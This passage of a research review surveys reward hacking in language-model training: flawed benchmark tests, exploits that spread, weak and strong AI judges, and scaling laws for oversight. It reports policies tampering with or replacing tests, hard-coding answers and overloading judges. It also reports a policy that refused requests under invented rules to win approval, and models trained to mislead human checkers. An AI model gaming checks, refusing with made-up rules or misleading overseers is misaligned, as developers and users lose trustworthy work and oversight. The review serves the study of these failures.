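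A model can still use fixes it has memorized after the history is removed and the network is blocked. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory. Overly strict tests probably make copying and memorization more useful, because knowing the developers' fix is the surest way to match details that the issue leaves out.

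### What repair costs and achieves

Twenty-three engineers worked a total of 404 hours to repair SWE-bench Pro, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audit flagged. If the developers' fix included behaviour that the tests checked but the instructions omitted, the engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer who had not seen the original task or fix then worked from the revised instructions alone, and the task stayed only if that engineer's solution passed. Every patch now runs in a clean environment, and agents can use the network only to contact the model.

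Correct solutions now pass reliably, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the remaining 642 tasks. But the 23 exploitable tasks that Rajan found out of 100 come from this repaired version. The engineers had removed most tasks with visibly weak tests but had strengthened the tests for only one task, so wrong patches could still pass tests with gaps that nobody had noticed.

Automated repair costs far less, but its success is easy to overestimate. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's early report that a loop of language models had repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Rajan later found that three of the 11 had never been exploitable. When Rajan ran the new tests against the known exploits for the other eight, only two repairs worked. The loop had relied on a model to judge whether each test blocked its exploit. Across four versions of the loop, 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan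 could check were wrong.

Rajan then required every new test to accept the correct fix and reject the wrong patch when run. Under that rule, the method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training collection and for all nine in Nvidia's. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, but the task may still have other exploits.

Zhang and colleagues had mixed results fixing both kinds of error. For over-strict tasks, they added the missing requirement to the issue, and 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. They also added 493 tests against wrong patches to 143 tasks, but these caught only a quarter of the passing but wrong patches in a later sample. Training on the audited tasks, even without those extra tests, improved results on other benchmarks by 2 to 3 percentage points.

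A single change can remove many exploits. In Ray's mathematics checker, requiring a marked final answer reduced the share of wrong responses accepted from 83 to 23 per cent, and stricter reading of numbers eliminated the remaining measured errors. In the short-program checker, ignoring printed text reduced the share of wrong responses accepted from 55 to 26 per cent, and hidden tests reduced it to zero. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering honest success. They also report that repairing the 18 worst MBPP test suites would remove about half of the undeserved reward. When flaws are this concentrated, a developer can get much of the benefit by auditing broadly and repairing only a few environments.

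### Private environments

All of these audits cover public benchmarks and datasets, so they don't show how common flaws are in the environments that large developers build or buy for their own training. The Anthropic study described earlier shows that models can learn exploits in a company's production coding environments, but doesn't give the share of those environments that had flaws.

Private environments could be better or worse than public ones. Their answers are less likely to have leaked, and a developer can examine millions of training responses to find exploits that outside auditors would miss. But outsiders can't inspect private environments, and outside scrutiny exposed many of the defects in the public benchmarks. A developer that generates many environments also can't easily have an engineer spend two hours on each suspect task.

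Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone reporting a training run give false-positive and false-negative rates for the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. For private environments, those rates would be more informative than the share of those environments with a known flaw, because they would show whether the policy was earning reward from the flaws.

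## When flaws in some environments change the whole model

An audit can estimate the share of flawed environments, such as the 22 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of Rajan's attackers exploited. That share alone doesn't predict how a policy trained on those tasks would behave, because the policy's behaviour also depends on whether the flaws have anything in common.

Suppose one programming exercise has no test for an empty list. A program that crashes on an empty list earns full reward there, but learning to write it gains the policy nothing on other exercises. Now suppose the software that runs the tests lets the policy replace them. Replacing the tests then earns reward on every exercise the software grades, and each reward makes the policy more likely to do it again on the next exercise. A training set in which every exercise has its own small gap could therefore do less harm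 than one in which a tenth of the exercises share the same faulty software.

### Training on tests with unrelated gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect of flaws that differ from task to task. Its author preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the design and the criteria for each conclusion before seeing the results. The policies trained on 250 Python exercises from MBPP. Half of the runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other half for passing the extended tests. Both halves used the same exercises, random seeds and amount of training. The main experiment trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight and five seeds for each set of tests.

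Before training, the audit described in the previous section flagged 77 of the 250 exercises as leaky. During training on the original tests, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded responses to those 77 exercises failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1 per cent for the other 173 exercises.

Policies trained on the original tests earned a measured reward 8.37 points higher than those trained on the extended tests. False positives account for nearly all of the difference, since they made up 8.8 per cent of all responses (and about 15 per cent of the rewarded ones). On 292 held-out exercises scored with extended tests, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. The upper confidence bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

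The loss is small partly because training improved the policies by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the held-out exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would still be a quarter to a half of that improvement. The damage may also have been concentrated in the 47 held-out MBPP exercises that the audit flagged as leaky, where policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five exercises accounted for 60 per cent of that gap, and a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

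### Why the accepted errors did not multiply

False positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the noise. New preregistered runs tested whether 400 steps were too few by training the DeepSeek model and a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 800 steps, with three seeds for each set of tests. The criterion for growth required the share of groups in which false positives earned all the reward to trend upward and to be higher in the second half of training than in the first, with support from a second measure. Neither model met any part of this criterion. The result is more convincing for DeepSeek than for Llama, because the Llama test had a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of about four points over the run.

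GRPO itself is part of the explanation. When a wrong program and a correct one both pass, they receive the same advantage, so training makes both more common without favouring either. Training pushed the policy solely towards errors only in groups where every accepted response was wrong. These were 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with any accepted response, and they were concentrated on the leakiest exercises. On exercises where every accepted answer in the audit had been wrong, 85 per cent of the groups with mixed rewards contained no correct solution. The policy could hardly solve those exercises before training, so it had little correct behaviour to lose.

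All 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest persistent source of errors were different, and a search of the accepted errors found no signs of deliberate exploitation. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. So the original tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and the study found no evidence that training had taught new ones.

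Another likely reason is that each exercise came up rarely. The published totals imply about 6,400 responses in a 400-step run, or roughly three groups of eight for each exercise, and six in an 800-step run. A mistake that works on only one exercise can earn reward only in those few groups, whereas an exploit that works on every exercise could earn it in any of the roughly 800 groups in the 400-step run. Doubling the number of steps is therefore only a modest test of what happens when a policy returns to the same flawed exercise many times.

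The number of accepted errors can grow even while their share of rewarded responses stays level, if correct and incorrect programs both pass more often. In the longer Llama runs, accepted errors as a fraction of all responses rose by about 0.16 points per 100 steps on one estimate, although another estimate was compatible with no change.

### When every task has the same flaw

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) similarly compared two checkers, but the flaw in one of them affected every task. As in the logic benchmark described earlier, the flawed checker accepted a list of the examples' labels in place of a general rule. The stricter checker tested whether the rule also held on an equivalent version of the problem. When the policy trained against the flawed checker, the two checkers' rewards diverged partway through training and the gap kept widening. Training against the stricter checker removed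 the incentive to list labels.

The harm also appeared in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where a four-billion-parameter model learned to explain decisions made by coded rules. A flawed checker supplied the reward, and an exact checker also scored every response. Training with one flawed checker lowered the model's true reward in every replication, and the drop was statistically significant in most. A second flawed checker, with a different structure, led to worse exploitation.

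All the training problems in *Shallow Beliefs* had exploitable tests, and the researchers gave the models hints about the exploits, as Anthropic did in its study of production coding environments. For example, a program could end before any test ran or return stored answers. The standard training run was a single pass of 24 steps. The researchers also produced comparison models that didn't exploit their tests by training on a version of the environment with all the known flaws patched.

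### Reachable, repeatable and common

The leaky MBPP tests and the shared flaws differ in more than the number of flawed environments. An exploit can dominate the policy's behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it, can reuse it without working out a new trick each time, and earns reward with it on many tasks. The table compares experiments that met different combinations of these conditions.

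| Experiment | Did the policy try it? | One reusable behaviour? | Where it worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Yes, as ordinary mistakes | No | Usually one exercise | Share of errors stayed flat |
| EleutherAI, 26 types of exploit | Rarely, unless asked | Yes, within each type | About 29 of 750 problems per type | Little or no exploitation |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no examples or hints | Rarely, in most models | Yes | Every puzzle | Two of eight models learned to exploit |
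| Khalifa and colleagues, prompt describes the flaw | Yes | Yes | Every puzzle | Nearly 100% exploitation |
| Wong and colleagues, hard LeetCode problems | Yes, without a hint | Yes | Every problem | Exploits took over in all ten runs |

The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues come closest to isolating the first condition, because the puzzles and the flaw stayed the same. During training with prompts that described the flaw, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited it almost every time. At test time, without the description, they almost never did. The models had learned to exploit the checker when told about the flaw, so even an exploit that dominated training didn't necessarily change their behaviour on other prompts.

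The other rows differ in model, task and training method, so they can't show that these conditions caused the different outcomes. Li and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the disagreement between the leaky-test study and Countdown-Code, but they call it a hypothesis and haven't tested it on language models.

### How many environments must share the flaw?

A small extension of the growth condition gives a rough answer. Let φ be the fraction of prompts that share a flaw, a the exploit's acceptance rate on those prompts, and s the success rate of honest attempts across all prompts. The exploit gets no reward on prompts without the flaw.

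If the policy can tell which prompts have the flaw, it can learn to use the exploit only there. The exploit can then spread on those prompts whenever a exceeds s, however small φ is. A small φ mainly makes the early rewards rarer. Suppose a step has 256 rollouts, the policy tries the exploit in 1 per cent of them, and the checker always accepts it where the flaw exists. The exploit is rewarded 2.56 times per step on average if every prompt has the flaw, but only 0.26 times if one prompt in ten does. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took off from an exposure below 1.92.

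If the policy can't tell the prompts apart, it tries the exploit everywhere and earns the reward at an average rate of φa. The exploit spreads only if

φa > s

Training would favour an exploit that always works on flawed prompts only if the share of prompts with the flaw exceeded the success rate of honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, more than 20 per cent of prompts would need to have the flaw, and if they succeed 60 per cent of the time, more than 60 per cent would. GRPO's rescaling shifts the exact threshold because it gives extra weight to rare successes.

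Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer in their experiment with 64 multiplication problems. With GRPO in groups of eight, the proportion of rewarded responses that were exploits fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one. The proportion rose instead of falling once about 27 per cent of the problems shared the answer, compared with about 7 per cent under plain gradient descent. The threshold therefore depends on the training method even when the model and problems are the same.

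They also varied the number of wrong answers that the checker accepted for each problem. Sharing accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how far training favoured exploits, and the checker's error rate accounted for 12 per cent.

The starting policy also mattered. When it gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem, the exploit became less common even if half of the problems accepted it, because the other half penalised it. When it gave that answer mainly on problems that accepted it, penalties were rarer and the exploit held up better.

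### Mixing sound prompts with flawed ones

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fully flawed environment with a half-flawed one, using the Countdown-Code puzzles and Qwen3-8B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the contaminated examples from the original experiment, after which it exploited the checker 4.7 per cent of the time. In the fully flawed environment, where every puzzle was open to tampering, two of the three unprotected training runs collapsed, and the average success rate on a version with no exploit fell far below the starting model's.

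In the half-flawed version, half of the prompts included a notice that the checker would ignore any tampering, and it did. The policy could keep learning arithmetic from these prompts even if it always tampered on the rest. It ended up about equally skilled at the puzzles under every training method compared, including training with no protection. Adding sound environments thus protected the policy's ability to do the task, but it didn't stop the policy from exploiting the flawed ones.

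The protection depended on whether the policy could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Ward and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, to sort lists in an environment where an exploit worked on half of the prompts. In one version, they removed an instruction that had marked the sound prompts, so that only a subtle difference in the order of the numbers distinguished the two kinds. The model then tried the exploit on every prompt and never learned to sort. If honest and exploitative answers earn the same reward, the formula predicts this result whenever the model can sort fewer than half of the lists correctly.

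A developer who mixes in environments without flaws therefore faces a trade-off. If the policy can distinguish them from the flawed ones, it can still learn the intended solution there, but it can also more easily limit its exploits to the environments that reward them. Making the two kinds indistinguishable lowers the exploit's average reward, but the policy may stop attempting the intended solution if those attempts earn even less.

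These language-model experiments tested only cases where half or all of the environments shared a flaw. They don't show what happens when the share is 2 or 5 per cent, which is closer to what audits of some agent benchmarks have found.

### Spread to prompts where training never rewarded the exploit

Exploits can also become more common in environments outside the training set. After training on the fully flawed Countdown-Code puzzles without protection, the models trained by Ward and colleagues exploited HumanEval exercises in about 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.4 per cent for the starting model. On LeetCode problems, the rate rose from 11.5 to about 63 per cent. About half of the LeetCode exploits hard-coded the answers to visible tests, which was not possible in the puzzles. The original Countdown-Code experiments had found similar transfer.

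Both sets of new tasks used almost the same two-file format as the puzzles. To test how much this mattered, Ward and colleagues took another group of models that had also learned to exploit the puzzles and tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format. With four of these formats, the exploitation rate stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's. The spread of exploitation therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely a new task resembles the flawed ones.

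The statistical model by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, allows exploits to spread between prompts within a training set. They fitted it to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when exploits would become dominant in a four-billion-parameter one. Across eight new training set-ups, their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. This accuracy is consistent with exploits spreading between prompts, but it doesn't separate that effect from everything else in the statistical model.

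Li and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as a case in which exploiting production environments led to broader misalignment, meaning that the models changed in more than how they handled their tests.

### Repairing shared flaws first

If shared flaws do more harm, repairing one should help more than repairing unrelated errors that affect the same number of problems. Li and colleagues tested this with a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 multiplication problems. One wrong answer was the same for every problem, and the other was specific to each. They compared removing the shared answer with removing all the specific ones. Each repair eliminated 64 errors, so the two would have looked equally good in an audit that only counted errors.

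After training, the policy was correct 98.7 per cent of the time with the shared answer removed and 90.9 per cent with the specific answers removed. At three times the learning rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points but varied considerably between runs. The repaired checker's average reward was at least 97.3 per cent in every condition, so nobody could have told from the training reward which repair had worked better.

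A model with separate parameters for each problem still showed a 6-point gap, because the starting policy didn't produce the two kinds of wrong answer equally often. That gap could explain most of the difference between the repairs at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate, about 32 points remained beyond that gap, which Li and colleagues attribute to learning shared between problems. A developer choosing what to repair first would therefore need to know both how often the policy already produces each exploit and how many environments accept it.

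## The capability gap between policy and checker

Developers usually leave a checker unchanged throughout a training run, but the responses it grades keep changing. A checker that graded the untrained policy's answers accurately may do much worse on the answers the policy writes 300 steps later. Developers can measure this capability gap directly by testing the checker's accuracy on the current policy's outputs. A fixed test set can't show the gap because its responses came from other models or an earlier version of the policy.

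The gap widens when the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers. The developer can narrow it by using a checker that catches more of them.

### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and grade one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders similarly rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger, and the same pattern appeared on knowledge questions and verbal reasoning.

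Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. When a strong model makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, the rest of its reasoning tends to follow from that mistake, so the solution looks correct.

A single accuracy figure can hide this decline. The table combines the two measured rejection rates with invented figures for how often each policy is right and how often the checker accepts correct work.

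| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses (assumed) | 30% | 80% |
| Correct responses accepted (assumed) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong responses rejected (measured) | 68% | 17% |
| Checker's overall accuracy | 76% | 79% |
| Youden's index J | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Wrong responses among those accepted | 44% | 18% |

The checker's overall accuracy rises slightly because the stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, so accepting its answers is usually right. But J falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. If the errors were random, training would push the stronger policy towards correct responses only 12 per cent as hard as it would with a perfect checker. A developer therefore needs to measure the two error rates separately.

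Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive stages of one training run, and their graders had no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi hypothesise that the effect extends to checkers that have an answer key, but note that nobody had measured it directly in reinforcement learning.

Checkers also reject more correct answers when problems are hard. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, graders rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that graders tend to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is often wrong. Like over-strict tests, these rejections favour exploits on problems where honest attempts already earn little reward.

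Huang and colleagues found that rules comparing a model's answer with an answer key almost never accepted a wrong answer, even from strong models, but rejected more correct ones as the models improved. On average, the rules recognised 92 per cent of the correct answers from two models trained for long reasoning, a lower share than for weaker models. The stronger models solved more complex problems, whose answers can be written in many equivalent forms. Under these rules, a more capable policy therefore loses reward for some of its correct answers but gains no new way to pass with a wrong one.

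### Training with a 4-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter checker

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on MBPP programming exercises. In two runs, instead of running the tests, they had a language model read each program and its tests and predict which tests would pass. They then scored the trained model on 90 other exercises by running the tests.

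| Source of reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained against the smaller judge reached its best score at step 39 and then got worse, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90 per cent of correct work, but a larger share of the work the smaller judge accepted was wrong.

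Plesner and colleagues caution against reading this as a direct effect of checker strength. They ran each judge only once, and each graded a different policy. When a policy is worse, more of the answers a judge accepts will be wrong, even if the judge is equally capable. Having both judges grade the same responses would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the policy.

### Weak and strong judges in rubric-based training

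A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to an open-ended question, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different developers graded the same responses but did not influence training.

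Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on science, with no upward trend.

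As the policy runs out of real improvements, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if the weak judge's error rate stays constant, so the rising share doesn't prove that the judge became easier to fool. Other results are better evidence of harm. The panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

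These outcomes fit a rough pattern from another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse and judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76 to 83 per cent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent.

Making the policy stronger had surprisingly little effect. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, keeping the weak judge. At all three sizes, including the original, the share of new credits that were mistaken started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. If the capability gap determined how much a policy exploits the judge, the largest policy should have exploited it most.

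The weaker judge's mistakes suggest why extra policy capability adds little. Its most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. It also accepted answers that were on the right general topic but never made the required claim. A 7-billion-parameter policy can already write both kinds of answer. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Each setting had only one training run, so a modest effect of policy size could have gone unnoticed.

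A stronger judge also can't compensate for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and under 9 per cent penalized errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The gap between policy and checker was fairly small in this run, and the designer's rubric caused most of the harm.

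### A policy that fooled the reference judge

The usual way to detect a gap is to regrade the policy's responses with a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this can fail. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score answers to a wide range of user requests. They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. Finally, they trained policies against the small judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' responses.

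Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern, in which scores rose under the training judge but eventually fell under the reference judge, even when the training judge had 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters scored very high under both judges.

The researchers read the responses and found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusals with invented rules and rate them favourably. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these responses, and so did GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers had already added a rule against manipulative answers to the judges' instructions.

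An eight-billion-parameter policy beat a judge about 15 times its size. The policy had up to 1,200 training steps to search for a weakness, while the judge assessed each response afresh. The small reasoning judge may also have made the search easier. Liu and colleagues trained it on the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and found that training on the reasoning was essential to its success. The small judge probably picked up some of the reference judge's weaknesses this way, which would let the policy learn to exploit them indirectly.

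This result weakens any measurement that uses a stronger model as the standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's outputs every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing difference between their scores as the sign of hacking. A constant bias in either judge can't make that difference grow. But if the policy learned to fool both judges, their scores would rise together and the developer wouldn't detect the hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring three judges to agree, though they don't rule out weaknesses that all the judges share. Adding more judges may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

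Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training, even though the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

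### Why size is not the whole matter

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel before choosing which to use. The last two columns give the share of all judged criteria that were mistakenly credited.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Mistaken credits, medical | Mistaken credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
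| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

A judge's parameter count is a poor guide to its strength, which depends on the task. A sixfold difference in size between the two GPT-OSS models changed agreement by less than two points. Qwen3-30B-A3B was by far the worst candidate at deciding whether a medical answer met a criterion, but a model of the same name was the successful 30-billion-parameter judge in the programming experiment, where it predicted whether programs would pass their tests. "A3B" means that the model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter judge it outperformed.

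A judge's type can matter more than its size. Huang and colleagues compared generative judges, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, with discriminative judges, which give the verdict directly. Simple patterns such as empty characters and garbled text fooled all the generative judges, including those fine-tuned for grading. The discriminative judges were much more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. One family of discriminative judges has versions with only 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. By comparison, Gupta and Joshi report that lone symbols and stock openers fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6 per cent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent.

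These findings seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges did better than the ones that scored directly. The tasks may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' judges had a reference answer, so they only needed to compare two short expressions, and reasoning gave a response more opportunity to mislead them. Liu and colleagues' judges had no reference and had to work out how good an answer was, which is hard to do without reasoning.

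Even a capable judge can reward a habit the developer doesn't want. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each of five judges, using the same rubric. On HealthBench, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, gave the longest answers. In a test that cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, 97 per cent of that policy's answers reached the limit, and it scored 0.208, compared with 0.266 for the untrained model. The judge in this experiment gave a single rating for the whole rubric rather than a verdict on each criterion, which may have made it easier to favour long answers.

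Combining two judges helped only when the researchers used the judges' disagreements. A plain average of the two judges' scores did worse than the better judge alone. The best combination gave more weight to confident ratings and ignored responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, and it raised the HealthBench score to 0.364. Ignoring those responses does not protect against an exploit that fools both judges.

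A judge can also fail because the policy overloads it. Researchers at Meta describe this in their 2025 paper on Gaia2, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks in simulated apps. Its checker combined exact rules with a language model that judged free text. When the researchers used an early version of the checker for training, the policy learned to put increasingly complex code into text fields until the judge wrongly accepted the results. They then added a check on the form of the text. The policy only had to produce input that the judge handled badly, which didn't require understanding the task better than the judge did.

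### Improving the checker as the policy changes

A developer can try to keep the gap from widening by updating the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on meaningless tokens that had previously fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses they had caused stopped. But when the researchers searched again, they found new tokens that fooled the improved judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning had removed the weaknesses the policy could find in those runs, but a longer run or a different policy might find others.

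Some developers use the policy itself as the checker, for example by treating the majority answer in a group as correct. The policy and checker are then always equally capable, but the grading can still become less accurate. In one such run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within roughly 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. When the policy and checker make the same mistake, the reward can't correct it. Gupta and Joshi also report that occasional checks by an independent source, such as proof software or correct labels for a fifth of the problems, prevented much of the damage.

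### People as checkers

The same thing can happen when people do the checking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects human preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

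The preferences rewarded answers that looked right, and the models became better at producing them, although nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. The time limits make the result most relevant to hurried checkers, but developers who collect many thousands of human ratings also have to limit the time spent on each.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues closely parallels the earlier one, but with a language model as the judge instead of a person. In both, the policy trained against a learned imitation of the judge's evaluations and won the judge's approval without doing the task. The later experiment shows that this can happen even when the judge doesn't get tired or run short of time.

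One remedy is to give human reviewers a model that helps them find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained models to point out mistakes in code, and these critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. They also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. This strengthens the checker, but the person's verdict then depends partly on a model that has its own weaknesses. OpenAI didn't train a policy against the assisted reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to get flawed work past them.

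Human verdicts are also an imprecise standard for measuring other checkers. The panel members that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with expert graders about as much as the experts in earlier rubric benchmarks agreed with one another. Once agreement reaches that level, a disagreement between judge and expert could be due to an error by either.

### Policies too weak to use a flaw

Gupta and Joshi conclude, partly from the work of Huang and colleagues, that a large gap does no harm if the policy is too weak to produce an exploit. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, for example, a small model never wrote the word that would have guaranteed its reward.

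In their 2022 simulations, Pan and colleagues found that true reward sometimes fell suddenly as policies got larger. They called the points where this happened capability thresholds. They also varied the precision of the policy's actions and observations and the length of training.

A gradual change in ability can cause a sudden drop. Suppose an exploit needs five steps to succeed, and the policy attempts it in one rollout out of five. If each step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the whole exploit succeeds in 0.24 per cent of attempts, and 256 rollouts contain 0.12 successes on average. If each step succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the average is 4.0. Doubling the reliability of each step therefore makes the exploit 32 times as common. It also raises the average above 1.92, the exposure below which no exploit took off in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues.

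An exploit that needs no skill, such as outputting a single punctuation mark, has no such threshold. Any policy can produce it, and it is delayed only because policies rarely do.

A more capable policy is also better at the intended solution, so it isn't always more likely to exploit a flaw. The invented figures below show how the growth condition applies to a policy as it improves.

| Policy | Exploit accepted | Honest attempts rewarded | Favoured by training |
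|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 5% | Intended solution |
| Intermediate | 70% | 30% | Exploit |
| Strong | 85% | 95% | Intended solution |

The policy most at risk in this example can use the exploit but can't yet do the task reliably. Developers tend to choose problems near the limit of what a policy can do, which keeps the policy in the middle row. The last row also assumes that the checker sometimes rejects the exploit. Stronger policies may push the acceptance rate close to 100 per cent by writing more convincing wrong answers, and honest attempts could then never earn more reward than the exploit.

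### Scaling laws for oversight

Some researchers have tried to predict how well a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark treat supervision as a game between an overseer and the system it checks. They give each player an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the overseer's rating for the game is D points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

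1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. A player's rating in a given game rises with its general capability, but levels off when the player is too weak to play at all or has mastered the game. The researchers fitted these curves to language models playing four games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" examines nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. When the final system is 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer in general capability, the paper estimates that the whole chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in three other oversight games. The chance of success can therefore differ widely at the same general capability gap, depending on how the checking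 works.

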